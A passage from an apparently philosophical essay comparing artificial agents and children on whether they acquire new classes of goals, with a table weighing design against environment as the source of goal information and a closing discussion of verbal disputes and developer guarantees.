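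Sometimes we can't sensibly divide the credit for a goal between the designer and the environment. Suppose each sets a switch, and the agent learns to seek red objects if the switches match and blue ones if they don't. We learn nothing about which goal the agent will acquire from either switch alone, but once we know one, the other provides one bit of information. If we credited both the designer and the environment with that bit, we would count two bits for an outcome that contains only one.

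We can also ask whether the agent would learn the same things in any environment. This is close to what many people mean by "innate", and comparing environments can provide evidence, as with Péré and colleagues' ball and arrow. The question has to be limited to some range of environments, since a child learns nothing in one without food, and the choice of range can affect the answer.

| Agent | Could its designer list the goals in advance? | Does experience change which goals it reaches? | Where does the information come from? | Would it learn the same in any environment? |
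|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursemaid | Yes, once the babies' names are known | Only by changing names, numbers and which babies need help | Almost all from the design | Same templates, different babies |
| Learner of goal spaces | Its possible codes, yes; what they will stand for, only by considering every set of images | Yes, it can't aim for ball positions until training gives it a code for them | Much from the images, with a strong influence from the network and training | No |
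| Writer of reward programs | As programs, yes, with undetected duplicates | Yes, mainly by changing which programs it finds and keeps | Largely from human text, which may count as design or experience | Probably not, though its language model would favour similar goals |
| Child | No, there is no design to read | Yes, as learning to count shows | Unknown, and disputed | Attachment to a caregiver, probably; checkmate, no |

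The answers about the nursemaid don't depend on how we classify its goals. Even if we call the rescue of baby 11 a new class of goal, the designer could have written down its form before the baby arrived. The learner of goal spaces is the clearest case in which the dispute is partly about words. Whether it has a new class of goals depends on whether we describe its weights or what its codes stand for. Under either description, though, a copy that has seen only arrows can't aim for positions of the ball.

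How we describe the writer of reward programs affects one of the answers as well as the label. In Habitats, most of the knowledge about which goals are interesting comes from a language model that learned from human writing. That writing is part of the agent's experience if we regard the language model as the agent, but part of its design if the agent begins its life with the trained model inside it. We would have to decide when the agent's life begins before we could divide the information between experience and design.

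The answers for a child are uncertain mostly because researchers lack the facts. No one can raise identical copies of a child in a thousand environments or directly inspect the logical resources it starts with. People can also disagree about motives without using the disputed words. A nativist and an opponent can agree that a chess player loves the game but make different predictions about whether she would keep playing if chess no longer offered her rivalry, rank or play.

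Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. But Chalmers points out that words still matter when something practical depends on them, as in a contract. A developer might guarantee that an agent will never acquire a new class of goals. If the contract classifies goals by their primitives and the agent writes its goals in Python, the agent can pursue any goal that a program can score without the developer breaking the guarantee.
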